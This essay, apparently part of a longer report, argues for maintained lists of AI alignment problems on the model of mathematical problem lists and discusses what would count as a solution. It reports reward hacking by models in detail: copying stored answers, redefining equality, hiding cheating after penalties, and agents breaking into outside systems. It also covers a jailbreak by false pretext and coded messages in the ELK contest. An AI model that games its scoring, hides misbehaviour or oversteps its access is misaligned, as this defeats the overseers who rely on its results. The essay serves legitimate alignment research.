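By 2025 models could cheat the programs that scored their work. METR, which evaluates AI systems, described examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and a scoring program would time it and compare its output with a correct answer. o3's program found the correct answer already in the running scoring program and returned it. It also disabled a step that the timing depended on. On another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. METR found such cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function there.

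Earlier AI systems often seemed to hack rewards out of ignorance. One well-known agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race, but it had no information about how people meant the game to be played. By contrast, when METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics task fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. On one task it planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs, and adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%.

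In 2016 a system that could explain what its users wanted would have seemed like a large part of the solution. By 2025 developers had such systems, and the problem was how to train them to act on what they knew when cheating earned a higher score. METR warned that penalising the cheating people detect may teach models to cheat in less visible ways, so a drop in obvious cases would call for closer checking. It thought that fixing the scoring code whenever someone finds an exploit was better, though harder.

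METR notes that people now use "reward hacking" for almost any cheating on a task, even though models receive no reward during its evaluations. On one task, the model often tried to read answers that did not exist. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking too, because the model might have learned the habit by cheating successfully in training.

Rogero (2026), writing for MIRI in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that by 2026 some agents were going well outside their assigned tasks to find out how they would be scored, and in the worst case broke into other organisations' computers. Repairing the scoring code is no longer enough, because a solution now has to work even when an agent can reach far beyond that code. Rogero finds general agreement that harder-to-exploit tests reduce cheating, but no remedy that has kept up with more capable models. It is unclear whether more capable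 models cheat more often. In two of the comparisons Rogero cites they generally did, with a different company's models as the exception in each, and in a third they cheated less.

The 2016 question of how to stop a system from gaming its reward function would still make sense on a list today. But a reader who wanted to work on it would not know whether to build a delusion box, fit a curve or secure a computer network.

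### What became of the older lists

The other four problems from 2016 have also changed, some more than others. Scalable oversight was mainly about the expense of having people judge an AI system's work. Amodei and colleagues suggested an experiment in which an agent sees its reward on a random 10% of its attempts, and asked whether it could learn nearly as fast as if it saw every reward. Someone could in principle have judged every attempt. The problem has since been restated, and the term now usually refers to the harder problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge, however much time they have.

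Later lists placed the problem of distributional shift, in which a system faces conditions unlike those it was trained in, under broader categories. The original goals were for the system to often perform well in the new conditions and to detect when it was performing badly. The 2021 roadmap by Hendrycks and colleagues puts the first goal roughly under robustness and the second under monitoring.

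Amodei and colleagues thought safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the five problems. One of their remedies was to let an agent make its mistakes in a simulation. That is a good remedy as long as the agent cannot get out of the simulation, but the events of 2026 make this harder to assume.

The problem of avoiding side effects has kept its old example the longest. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still explains it with the cleaning robot, although a modern assistant is more likely to damage files than to break a vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares the definitions of three of the five problems with real cases to find aspects that current frameworks miss. This comparison is useful, but it came eight years after the list, and nobody had the job of revising the original entries afterwards.

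The agent foundations agenda of Soares and Fallenstein has aged differently. A formal induction problem for an agent inside its environment is about an idealised agent, so it means the same thing whichever systems developers are using. But people can change their minds about whether the answer will arrive in time to be useful. Soares and Fallenstein had thought they might have decades, but in January 2024 MIRI, the agenda's main sponsor, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. This change is no evidence that the questions were bad or that anyone had answered them. The condition that the work could not safely be left to AI systems also needs to be reconsidered, now that those systems have become very good at proving theorems.

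The *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* became dated in less than two years, by Nanda's own account. Its upkeep included a shared spreadsheet where people were asked to put a date beside any problem they were working on, so that others could tell whether the interest was recent. In January 2025 Nanda co-wrote the longer list with Sharkey and colleagues, which partly restated the field's problems. That December, Nanda (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team he leads at Google DeepMind had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would now choose problems that seemed directly important for making advanced AI go well, and measure progress on test tasks.

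Nanda's change of mind affects whether a newcomer should spend two weeks on the problem about five-digit addition, although it doesn't show that the problem was badly posed or that its answer has changed. Newcomers who read the original posts won't learn that Nanda changed his mind unless someone adds a note.

### Lists that mathematicians maintain

Hilbert published his problems once, but other mathematicians have kept lists up to date for decades. Group theorists have had the Kourovka Notebook since 1965, when M. I. Kargapolov proposed it. The 21st and latest edition of *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* (Khukhro and Mazurov, 2014) came out in 2026 with 150 new problems. More than 500 people have contributed to the notebook.

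Rob Kirby published lists of topology problems in 1978 and 1997. In *K3*, Baykur, Kirby and Ruberman credit these lists with a fundamental part in the field's progress and unity. The three also led the work on a third list, which appeared in 2026. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started the Erdős Problems website in 2023 to collect the questions that Paul Erdős had scattered over more than a thousand papers and many letters.

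All three record what has happened to a problem since it was posed. In the Kourovka Notebook, a solved problem gets a star and a short answer with a reference, and a later edition moves it to an archive. The remaining problems keep their old numbers, so a reference in a 1970 paper still leads to the right problem. Khukhro and Mazurov have recently added a separate mark for AI-generated solutions that no mathematician has confirmed, and they tell readers to treat such problems as unsolved. The entry for Problem 4.13, from 1973, already cites two solutions from late November 2026.

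Bloom's site labels problems as open, proved or disproved, and shows when someone has checked the proof in Lean. Each open problem has a warning that "open" is only the owner's current belief, and that readers should search the literature before spending much effort. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that two enthusiasts announced that an AI model had solved problem 333. A few hours later, another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977.

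Even in number theory, it can be unclear whether a problem is open or solved. Someone may prove a statement for all sufficiently large numbers but leave a finite computation that no existing computer could complete. In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (Huschenbeth, 2026), an online discussion about how to count the open problems, Bloom said that deciding when such problems are solved is "somewhat of a matter of taste". The database behind the site therefore has finer labels, including one for problems that a finite computation would decide.

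The editors also correct faulty statements. Erdős was sometimes ambiguous, so Bloom has had to work out the most sensible version of a question before posting it. In September 2025 users pointed out that he might change a problem's wording after someone had translated it into Lean, so that the two versions no longer matched. Bloom added a "last edited" date. The Kourovka editors also alter and correct old entries, and in rare cases they remove a problem at its author's request because it was ill-conceived or is no longer topical. Some problems lost their interest when mathematicians completed the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of all finite groups. So mathematical problems can go out of date too, although in these cases only people's knowledge of the groups had changed.

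Lists of mathematical problems can record partial results beside the problem. Problem 2.45 in the Kourovka Notebook includes a conjecture by P. Hall that a certain subgroup is finite and that its size divides a power of a given number. The editors note that counterexamples have refuted the divisibility claim, while finiteness remains open. Similarly, Manolescu and Rozenblyum say in *Undecidability Problems for Semifree DG Algebras* that their theorems resolve half of Problem 5.16 in Kirby's new list of topology problems.

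Erdős sometimes paid for partial progress. One of his questions concerns Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. He asked whether an infinite Sidon set can have nearly $N^{1/2}$ members up to $N$, for all large $N$. A simple construction gives about $N^{1/3}$. Erdős first offered $25 for any construction with a power of $N$ above 1/3, and later $100 for one that beat $N^{1/3}$ by any factor that grows without limit. The prize for the full problem is $500. Imre Ruzsa has since reached a power of about 0.41, and Bloom's entry for the problem records the intermediate results, so a newcomer can see how far people have got and what the next useful improvement would be.

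### Whether alignment should copy them

For day-to-day upkeep, lists like the Kourovka Notebook are better models for an alignment list than Hilbert's. If Amodei and colleagues' list had worked the same way, an editor could have commented in 2022 that learned reward models raise a new form of the problem, and in 2025 that ignorance no longer explains the behaviour. People working on the older form would have known where their work fitted.

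A maintained list can also gain new problems as fast as people solve the old ones. Willems (2026) reports in *Erdős problems in the AI era* that the Erdős database had 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, 576 resolved and 645 unresolved. Since the first snapshot in Willems's count, the resolved share had risen from 35.5% to 47.2%, but the number of unresolved problems had barely changed because contributors had added 229 new problems.

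Hilbert's list is still better in one respect. It showed where he thought mathematics should go, which a collection with an up-to-date status for every entry may not do. Erdős's problems range from deep conjectures to minor puzzles. Bloom hoped that modern methods would solve many of the obscure ones and leave a core of hard, interesting questions, but that would select problems by whether they remain unsolved. Kirby's successors chose more deliberately. According to Quanta Magazine's *A New Agenda for Low-Dimensional Topology* (2024), they looked for problems whose solution could change the field, and Baykur expected that perhaps a small percentage might be solved within two or three years. An alignment list could combine a short statement by named people about what matters most with a longer set of entries that editors maintain.

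Someone has to keep a list of alignment problems up to date. Kirby's second and third lists came 19 and 29 years after their predecessors, which was tolerable in topology. Even the Kourovka Notebook's interval of two to four years would be too long for alignment, given how much reward hacking changed between 2022 and 2025. Bloom's website is closer to the right speed, but it began as one person's private project. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) is a recent catalogue of alignment research that gives the theory behind each approach, some of the people involved and an estimate of staffing. However, its entries are about research programmes, and a funder would need something more specific to learn which questions are still open.

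A popular list can also become a benchmark that developers train their systems to do well on. AI companies noticed that Bloom's site was in effect a benchmark, but this did mathematics little harm because a proof of an Erdős problem is valid even if it was produced to score well. A public list of reward hacks would be more of a problem, because developers could train their systems to avoid the specific hacks listed, and the systems might go on using others. The editors should publish some examples and withhold others.

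An alignment problem may need to be reopened as AI systems change, because a method that stops reward hacking in this year's models may fail in next year's. Problems in the Kourovka Notebook don't need to be reopened for this reason, since a correctly proved theorem about groups stays proved. An entry that marks an alignment problem as solved should therefore state which systems the solution works for and as of what date.

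### A worked entry for reward hacking

The entry below shows how an editor might restate the problem in December 2026. No organisation has adopted it, and the editor of a real list would need to settle the details with the people who work on the problem.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Reward hacking by agents that can act on their own scoring |
| Version | 4, December 2026. Version 1 (2016) covers simple agents with hand-written rewards, version 2 (2022) covers learned reward models, and version 3 (2025) covers coding agents that tamper with tests. Version 2 remains open as a separate problem. |
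| Question | How can developers train an agent so that, when it finds a way to score well that its users would reject, it leaves the trick alone and reports it? |
| Systems covered | Agents built on language models and trained partly by reinforcement learning, which can run code and use other tools, alone or in groups |
| Assumptions | (a) The agent can usually tell what its users want. (b) The scoring has flaws that the developers have not found. (c) The agent may be able to reach the scoring code, or information about it. (d) People can recognise a hack if they have the full record and enough time. |
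| Cases to handle | A program that copies the scorer's stored answer; a program that redefines "equals"; an agent that looks for answers that do not exist; an agent that stops its visible cheating after a monitor penalises it |
| Partial results to record | Methods that work only for some tasks or models; methods that limit the harm from reward hacking without stopping it; evidence that a proposed method fails |
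| Review date | 1 June 2027, or within a month of good evidence that an assumption has failed |
| Retire as solved | When the list's judges have accepted a solution and it has also held up on the next generation of the systems covered. The entry then names those systems and the date. |
| Retire as replaced | When developers have largely stopped using such agents, or when assumption (a) or (d) no longer holds. The entry then links to its successor. |
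| Withdraw as ill-posed | When informed reviewers who see the same records often disagree about what counts as a hack, and clearer wording does not help |

The scope leaves out some behaviour that other people would call reward hacking. Rogero mentions image classifiers that were supposed to detect pneumonia but had learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and did badly on unfamiliar scans. These classifiers also scored well for the wrong reason, but they could not inspect or alter their scoring, and a remedy for them might be useless for a coding agent. They belong in a separate, linked entry.

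The most useful recent work on reward hacking doesn't solve the problem, so a list needs to record partial results. Anthropic found that models which learn to reward hack in training also become more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, can weaken this link. The model may still exploit its tests, so a list that labels problems only "open" or "solved" would keep this one open and leave out the result. An editor's comment could record what the technique does, on which models, and the gaps later work has found.

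The entry is deliberately written so that the problem can't be retired just because people have stopped seeing obvious cheating. A real solution should lower the rate of observed cheating, but METR would expect the same drop if models had learned to hide it. The editors would have to ask how hard people had looked, and whether the developers had trained the models against the same monitor that now detects less cheating.

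An editor should also avoid quietly changing the question to fit what the latest method can do. If someone solves the problem only for agents that cannot see their scoring code, the editor should record a partial result for version 4, not rewrite the problem as version 5 and mark it solved. Keeping every earlier version visible, with its date, makes such changes easy to spot.

Assumption (d) may well be the first to fail. METR already finds that recognising a hack can require close reading of the code and knowledge of the task, and it expects that people might one day lose confidence in their own reviews. If that happened, nobody could say with much confidence whether an agent had cheated, and improving the scoring code would not help. It would then make sense to close this entry and continue under scalable oversight, because the main problem would be how people can judge an agent's work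 at all.

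## Agreeing what would count as a solution

Marking a listed problem as solved requires a success criterion, a condition fixed in advance for judging whether the problem has been solved. In mathematics the criterion is usually a correct proof. Even so, the Clay Mathematics Institute has several pages of rules on when a proof earns its $1 million prize.

### The Clay Institute's rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) sets four conditions for a proposed solution. It must answer the questions in the problem's official statement, not just a closely related question. It must have appeared in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must have come to accept it. The institute then decides whether to examine the solution more closely. If it does, it appoints a committee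 of at least three people, including two experts in the area, and makes its decision after they report.

The rules also cover disproofs. For P versus NP and Navier–Stokes, a proof in either direction can win the full prize. For the other problems, a counterexample can win it only if the institute thinks it effectively settles the question. If the counterexample exposes only a special case, and the conjecture survives once someone excludes that case or restates the problem, the institute may pay the author a small sum from other funds. The $1 million then stays available for the revised problem.

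These criteria leave much to the institute's judgment. The words "sole discretion" appear about ten times in the rules, covering whether a solution is complete, whether mathematicians have accepted it, and how to interpret the rules. The institute normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years and gives unsuccessful authors no explanation. It can also relax the publication requirements if experts advise that the solution is probably right. Some discretion is sensible. Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online and never sent it to a journal, so a rigid rule about journals would have excluded the first person to solve a Clay problem.

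The institute can leave "general acceptance" undefined because mathematicians largely agree on what a proof is. Its rules mostly make it wait until specialists have settled their disagreements. An alignment funder could copy the official statements, the waiting period and the committee, but alignment researchers might never generally accept a solution, because they disagree about what evidence would show that a method works. Two years is also a long time to wait when a method is meant for this year's models.

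The small prize for a counterexample is easier to adopt. A funder could pay anyone who shows that an entry's wording allows an answer nobody wants, as the example of the robot with the heavy box did for one definition of side effects. The main prize would remain available for solving the corrected problem.

### What "solved" might mean for alignment

The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for what researchers in a mature field share, including their standards for judging an answer. Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it does not yet have this common ground. If they are right, someone compiling a list of alignment problems cannot leave the success criteria to the specialists.

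Some recent work makes the label less convincing. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic names several areas where researchers can now measure progress. One measure is automated auditing, in which an AI system puts the model under test into a tempting situation, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI system then judges the record. Leike calls this the best alignment metric so far, though "very imperfect", and reports large improvements during 2025.

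A second measure, called performance gap recovered, is for experiments in which a weak supervisor trains a strong model. Let $w$ be the weak supervisor's own score on a task, $c$ the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and $s$ its score after training on the weak supervisor's answers. Then

$$PGR = \frac{s-w}{c-w}.$$

A value of 1 means the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. People who accept measures like these already share much of what Kuhn meant by a paradigm. A field can also have several paradigms at once, as engineering does.

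However, calculating $c$ requires the correct answers. Leike still regards alignment as unsolved because people will no longer have those answers once models do work that nobody can follow. His colleague Evan Hubinger agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). He describes most current models as pretty well aligned, but expects overseers of smarter systems to have "no way of obtaining ground truth".

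Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty by another colleague, Chris Olah, that runs from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP. Alignment would be only as hard as the steam engine if developers just had to train away misbehaviour they could easily detect. Hubinger thinks it could well be as hard as Apollo, and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. Of the three, only P versus NP has an official problem statement like those published by the Clay Mathematics Institute. Apollo had a clear goal, to land a man on the Moon and bring him home, but the goal did not specify the method. Engineers improved steam engines for generations without anyone needing to declare the problem solved.

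Other researchers are more optimistic, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026). Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, and thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Yet in September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

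Part of this disagreement comes from the different systems that people have in mind. Someone can be satisfied with the alignment of today's models and still think that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a definition for the harder case in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (Carlsmith, 2025). He starts from two goals. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems that nobody intended to seek power end up as the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means having access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do. To solve the problem, people must achieve both, and must also build superintelligent agents and become able to use their main abilities safely. There are other ways not to fail:

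| If nobody loses control, and people... | With the main benefits | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| build no superintelligent agents | Avoided, a victory | Avoided, at a cost |
| build them, but cannot safely use their main abilities | Handled, a victory | Handled, at a cost |
| build them, and can safely use their main abilities | Solved | Does not arise |

Carlsmith mainly wants safe superintelligent help with whatever comes next, so his standard for "solved" is deliberately modest. It doesn't require that people can go on to build still more capable systems safely, or that careful developers can keep up with reckless ones. A developer could meet it even while another developer's rogue system was about to take over. Leike aims for an earlier milestone, a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust to do it well.

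### The argument that alignment cannot be solved

The definition matters most when a policy depends on it. MIRI wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Such a ban might end much sooner under Leike's milestone than under Carlsmith's definition. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) quotes MIRI's sentence as an example of what he considers a mistaken view, that people can solve alignment once and for all and then safely carry on. He argues that alignment is ill-defined and unsolvable in general, and that solving it would not be enough.

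Großmann argues that if people call a system misaligned whenever its actions turn out badly, the charge is almost impossible to refute. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, exactly as its users wished. If transformers later caused severe harm, people judging by results would have to call that system misaligned. Großmann therefore wants the target of alignment fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what people could have known at the time. But people disagree about the target and change their minds, and AI systems may influence what people come to want.

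Großmann considers two replies. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process, which would not require everyone to share the same values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says that it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process. Dai and Xiao say that developers can manage conflicting objectives together without resolving the conflict. Großmann answers that this still takes continuing moral choices. Both of his objections seem right for an entry called "align AI with human values". They are much weaker against an entry on reward hacking, where the list-maker can say which behaviour counts and leave out most human values.

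Großmann then argues that even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee in general that a complex system will meet it. Monitors miss things, training relies on imperfect stand-ins for what people want, and a complete check may be impossible to compute. One reply is Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach that combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a program that verifies the system against both. Großmann points out that the guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification.

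Another reply is that nearly perfect alignment would be enough. Großmann answers that rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it ten million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day. This is a serious objection if the failures can spread or do irreversible harm, but ten a day may be acceptable if users can easily correct them. So a success criterion should state which failures it covers and how often each may happen.

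Großmann's last argument is that well-aligned systems can still harm society. For example, a program that sends police to areas with more recorded crime will lead them to record more crime there, which can make the program send even more police. Groups of individually well-behaved systems can also behave badly together. Some people reply that alignment is only meant to prevent catastrophes, but Großmann doubts that anyone can identify these in advance. His argument is about how much a solution would be worth, so it is a reason to fund other work as well, but it doesn't show that any particular alignment problem has no solution.

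The paper's title is stronger than its argument. Großmann accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but concludes that safety as a whole is a continuing task. This is close to a wicked problem, an idea the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973. A wicked problem has no definitive statement, stopping rule or final test, and people stop working on it when they run out of time, money or patience. Rittel and Webber were thinking of social policy, and gave solving an equation as an example of the opposite. On this view, alignment needs continual maintenance, like a good marriage or peace between countries.

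"Wicked problem" seems a fair description of the overall goal of alignment, but a wicked problem can contain ordinary ones. Engineers can find out whether a bridge will carry a 40-tonne lorry, even though their city will never finish planning its transport. A useful alignment list would consist mostly of questions that can be answered in the way the bridge question can.

### What an impossibility proof leaves open

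Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a procedure for deciding whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists, which settled the problem. Mathematicians still solve particular equations, though, and more than 20 years later Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns an infinite family of them.

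Several results about AI have the same form. Suppose an AI system runs a computer program $P$ and does something harmful if $P$ ever finishes. The system is harmful exactly when $P$ finishes, whatever program $P$ is. A procedure that could correctly sort all systems into harmful and harmless could therefore tell which programs finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use this kind of argument in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

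Großmann cites several related results. Alfonseca and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no general method can decide at run time whether an action will cause harm. Agarwal showed in 2026 that checking alignment over every possible input is undecidable for systems able to run any program. For simpler feed-forward networks, the same check is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

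Such proofs still leave developers several options. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm for certifying highly expressive systems can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. Developers who give up completeness can still have a checker that never approves an unsafe system, but it will also reject some safe ones. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) describes this trade-off for filters on a language model's output. If no algorithm can decide which outputs a policy forbids, then under the theorem's assumptions any filter that stops all of them must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Such a filter would be useless if it blocked everything, but a less restrictive one might still let through enough for a particular job.

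Developers also don't need a procedure that can check every possible system, because they choose which one to deploy. Engineers have proved an operating-system kernel correct, although no procedure could do the same for every program. Melo and colleagues similarly recommend building AI systems from operations already proved aligned. The impossibility proofs don't rule out this approach, but developers don't build today's large models this way, and adopting it may make AI systems much less capable.

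*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that the proofs rule out more. It contains a theorem that, under general conditions, an impossibility result for perfect safety still holds when people tolerate a small error. This is a good answer to the objection that only perfection is impossible. But if the original result was about checking every possible system, the new one is too, and a developer can still choose a system that is easier to check. The theorem alone doesn't justify calling the case against alignment "airtight", as the paper does.

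An impossibility proof can be more useful to developers when it identifies which aims conflict. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user upset a coworker. But when the user claimed to expect this treatment from a coworker and asked what to look out for, the model listed tactics with examples. A bully could therefore get the list by pretending to be a victim. Mattsson and colleagues ask whether a cleverer system could find advice that helps only sincere users.

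They model the situation as a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the table of payoffs $A$, but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. The AI has that power and gives advice. The attacker can solve any problem that the defender can, as well as systems of linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

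- In every game, the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the advice does not let the attacker work out his.
- The AI cannot tell the two apart, so both receive the same advice.

The reason is that the defender's best strategy gives away the attacker's. Suppose her strategy mixes a set $I$ of rows in the table, and $J$ is the set of columns that are the attacker's best replies. In almost all games, $I$ and $J$ have the same size. The attacker's best strategy $q$ uses only columns in $J$, and it makes every row in $I$ equally good for the defender. If $v$ is her average payoff when both play their best, then

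$$A_{I,J}\,q_J = v\mathbf{1}, \qquad \mathbf{1}^{\top}q_J = 1.$$

These linear equations have exactly one solution, and the attacker is able to find it.

Mattsson and colleagues use the theorem to identify what a developer might give up. A company could vet its users, or have the model ask follow-up questions that a real victim could answer more easily than a bully, although a patient bully might learn to imitate a victim. It could also settle for less helpful advice.

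In a second model, where the players lack information instead of computing power, saying less can even help the defender. There are four equally likely situations. In A and B the facts are useful only to the defender, and in C and D only to the attacker. The defender's average payoff is 1/2 if the AI reveals the situation every time, and also if it never does. If it identifies A and B but does not say which of C and D has occurred, her average is

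$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34.$$

The proof completely settles whether the three conditions are compatible, but a developer still has to decide how the model should reply to the next person who asks about a coworker. The editor of an alignment list should therefore record an impossibility proof as the solution to one formal problem, keep the practical problem open, and note which of the proof's assumptions a working method could violate.

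### Criteria for a single problem

The simplest success criterion for a practical problem is a threshold on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, an entry on reward hacking might count as solved when agents cheat on fewer than 1% of a hidden set of tasks. People can apply this criterion with little effort and compare methods without needing a committee to judge them.

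However, a benchmark may measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared many language models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed the models' general capability. A developer could do well on such a benchmark just by building a more capable model, and then present the result as progress on safety.

Later work has added the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Leike thinks this effect played a fairly minor part in Anthropic's progress. His team removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and the final model was less aware of them and less misaligned. Judges would want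 that kind of evidence alongside any score, but few outsiders could produce it for a company's model.

Even an accurate score gives little information about rare failures. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show what it will not do, even under pressure. For that purpose, the 0.1% of cases a system fails are more informative than the 99.9% it passes.

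The number of tests needed can be enormous. If a system fails each independent test with probability $p$, the chance that it passes all of $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. This drops below 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$, so ruling out a failure rate of $p$ with 95% confidence takes roughly that many tests without a failure. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Navaie doesn't propose this target for AI, since nobody has the data to justify a specific number, but does want stronger evidence when the possible harm is worse.

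A test can be more informative when researchers plant the fault themselves, because the judges then know the right answer, which they otherwise might not. Researchers train a "model organism", an AI system that misbehaves in a known way, and see whether a method can find or remove the misbehaviour. Hubinger suspects that such tests will provide the strongest evidence that a future training method is safe. They are a good criterion for detection methods, although a method that finds planted faults may still miss faults that arise on their own.

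A safety case can combine all this evidence with reasons for thinking that a test resembles real use, or that a failure would do limited harm. A critic can then dispute a particular step. But it isn't obvious when a safety case is complete, and a skilful writer can make weak evidence sound convincing, so whether it counts as a solution depends heavily on who reviews it. In a small pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their own limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie also acknowledges that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose system. Navaie prefers a comparison with clinical trials, which can't cover every patient but still make claims about a treatment more reliable and easier to contest.

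A list-maker can avoid much of this judgement by asking for a theorem. Experts can agree that a proof is correct, and it remains correct when the models change. But a theorem applies only to systems that satisfy its assumptions. If someone proved that a training method always produces honest agents in a simplified world, a developer would still need evidence that its own agents and surroundings were similar enough to those in the proof. A theorem completely solves an entry that asks a formal question, but for other entries it is only one part of a safety case.

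### The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest

Under another possible criterion, a proposed method passes if nobody can describe a situation in which it would fail. It requires neither a formal statement nor a finished system. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, used a version of this criterion in a contest in early 2022.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to answer honestly when the right answer is clear and the model knows it. In the standard example, an AI system called the predictor guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and hack the camera so that the picture still shows it in place. The predictor may know this will happen, while a person watching the video sees nothing wrong. The task is to train a second model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and truthfully answer questions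 such as "Is the diamond still there?"

People can provide training answers only for cases they understand, and two different reporters would match those answers. The direct translator reports what the predictor knows, while the human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when people are mistaken, and nobody can supply correct training answers for those cases.

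Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the contest as a game. An entrant proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" looks for a possible world, however unlikely, in which that strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. The centre wanted a strategy for which it could think of no counterexample, but an entrant could win a prize for a proposal that handled every counterexample published so far. When the centre added a counterexample to its public list, later entrants had to handle that one too. Prizes ran from $5,000 for meeting this requirement to $50,000 for an especially promising idea that the centre had not considered.

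For example, several entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers varied more with the predictor's internal state. They reasoned that if the real diamond and the hacked camera produce the same video, the direct translator gives different answers in the two cases, while the human simulator gives the same ones. But a dishonest reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary a lot without being true. The organisers had already listed this kind of counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only an honourable mention.

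Other entrants wanted to reward a reporter whose answers helped a second AI system with its own task. A reporter could cheat by hiding coded messages in its choice of words. The organisers gave an honourable mention to proposals that failed in this way. They awarded prizes to versions that blocked the simple codes, because they could defeat these only by making a further pessimistic assumption about the world. The organisers therefore had to judge when an assumption was new enough to count. They admitted that they had made many fuzzy decisions and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. The centre had warned entrants that the rules were not "fully precise".

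In the first round, 25 people sent in 30 proposals, and eight of them shared $70,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end, the center had received 197 proposals. It awarded a total of $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but nobody won $50,000.

The contest did not settle whether ELK has a solution. The organisers found some new ideas and counterexamples, but they had already considered the approaches in most entries. Afterwards, one organiser put the chance of solving the problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three. The Alignment Research Center then published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, a new open problem that it considered central to its approach. The presumption is that two things are unrelated until there is a reason to connect them, and mathematicians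 rely on it to estimate how many pairs of primes differ by two.

The counterexample rule worked well for rejecting proposals. Entrants could learn that an idea failed without training a large model, and everyone could use the growing list of failures. The rule is harder to justify as a test of success. It may be too strict, because a method could work on every system that people build and still fail in an invented world. It may also be too lenient, because a proposal can pass if nobody has thought of the right objection.

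Mathematicians have had similar surprises. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The conjecture first fails at 906,150,257. Anyone with a computer can check such a counterexample once it is found, whereas the ELK organisers had to decide whether an imagined world was a fair objection. If a list uses this criterion, its editors should mark a surviving proposal as "unbroken" instead of "solved", and record who has tried to break it and for how long.

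## Checking a claimed solution

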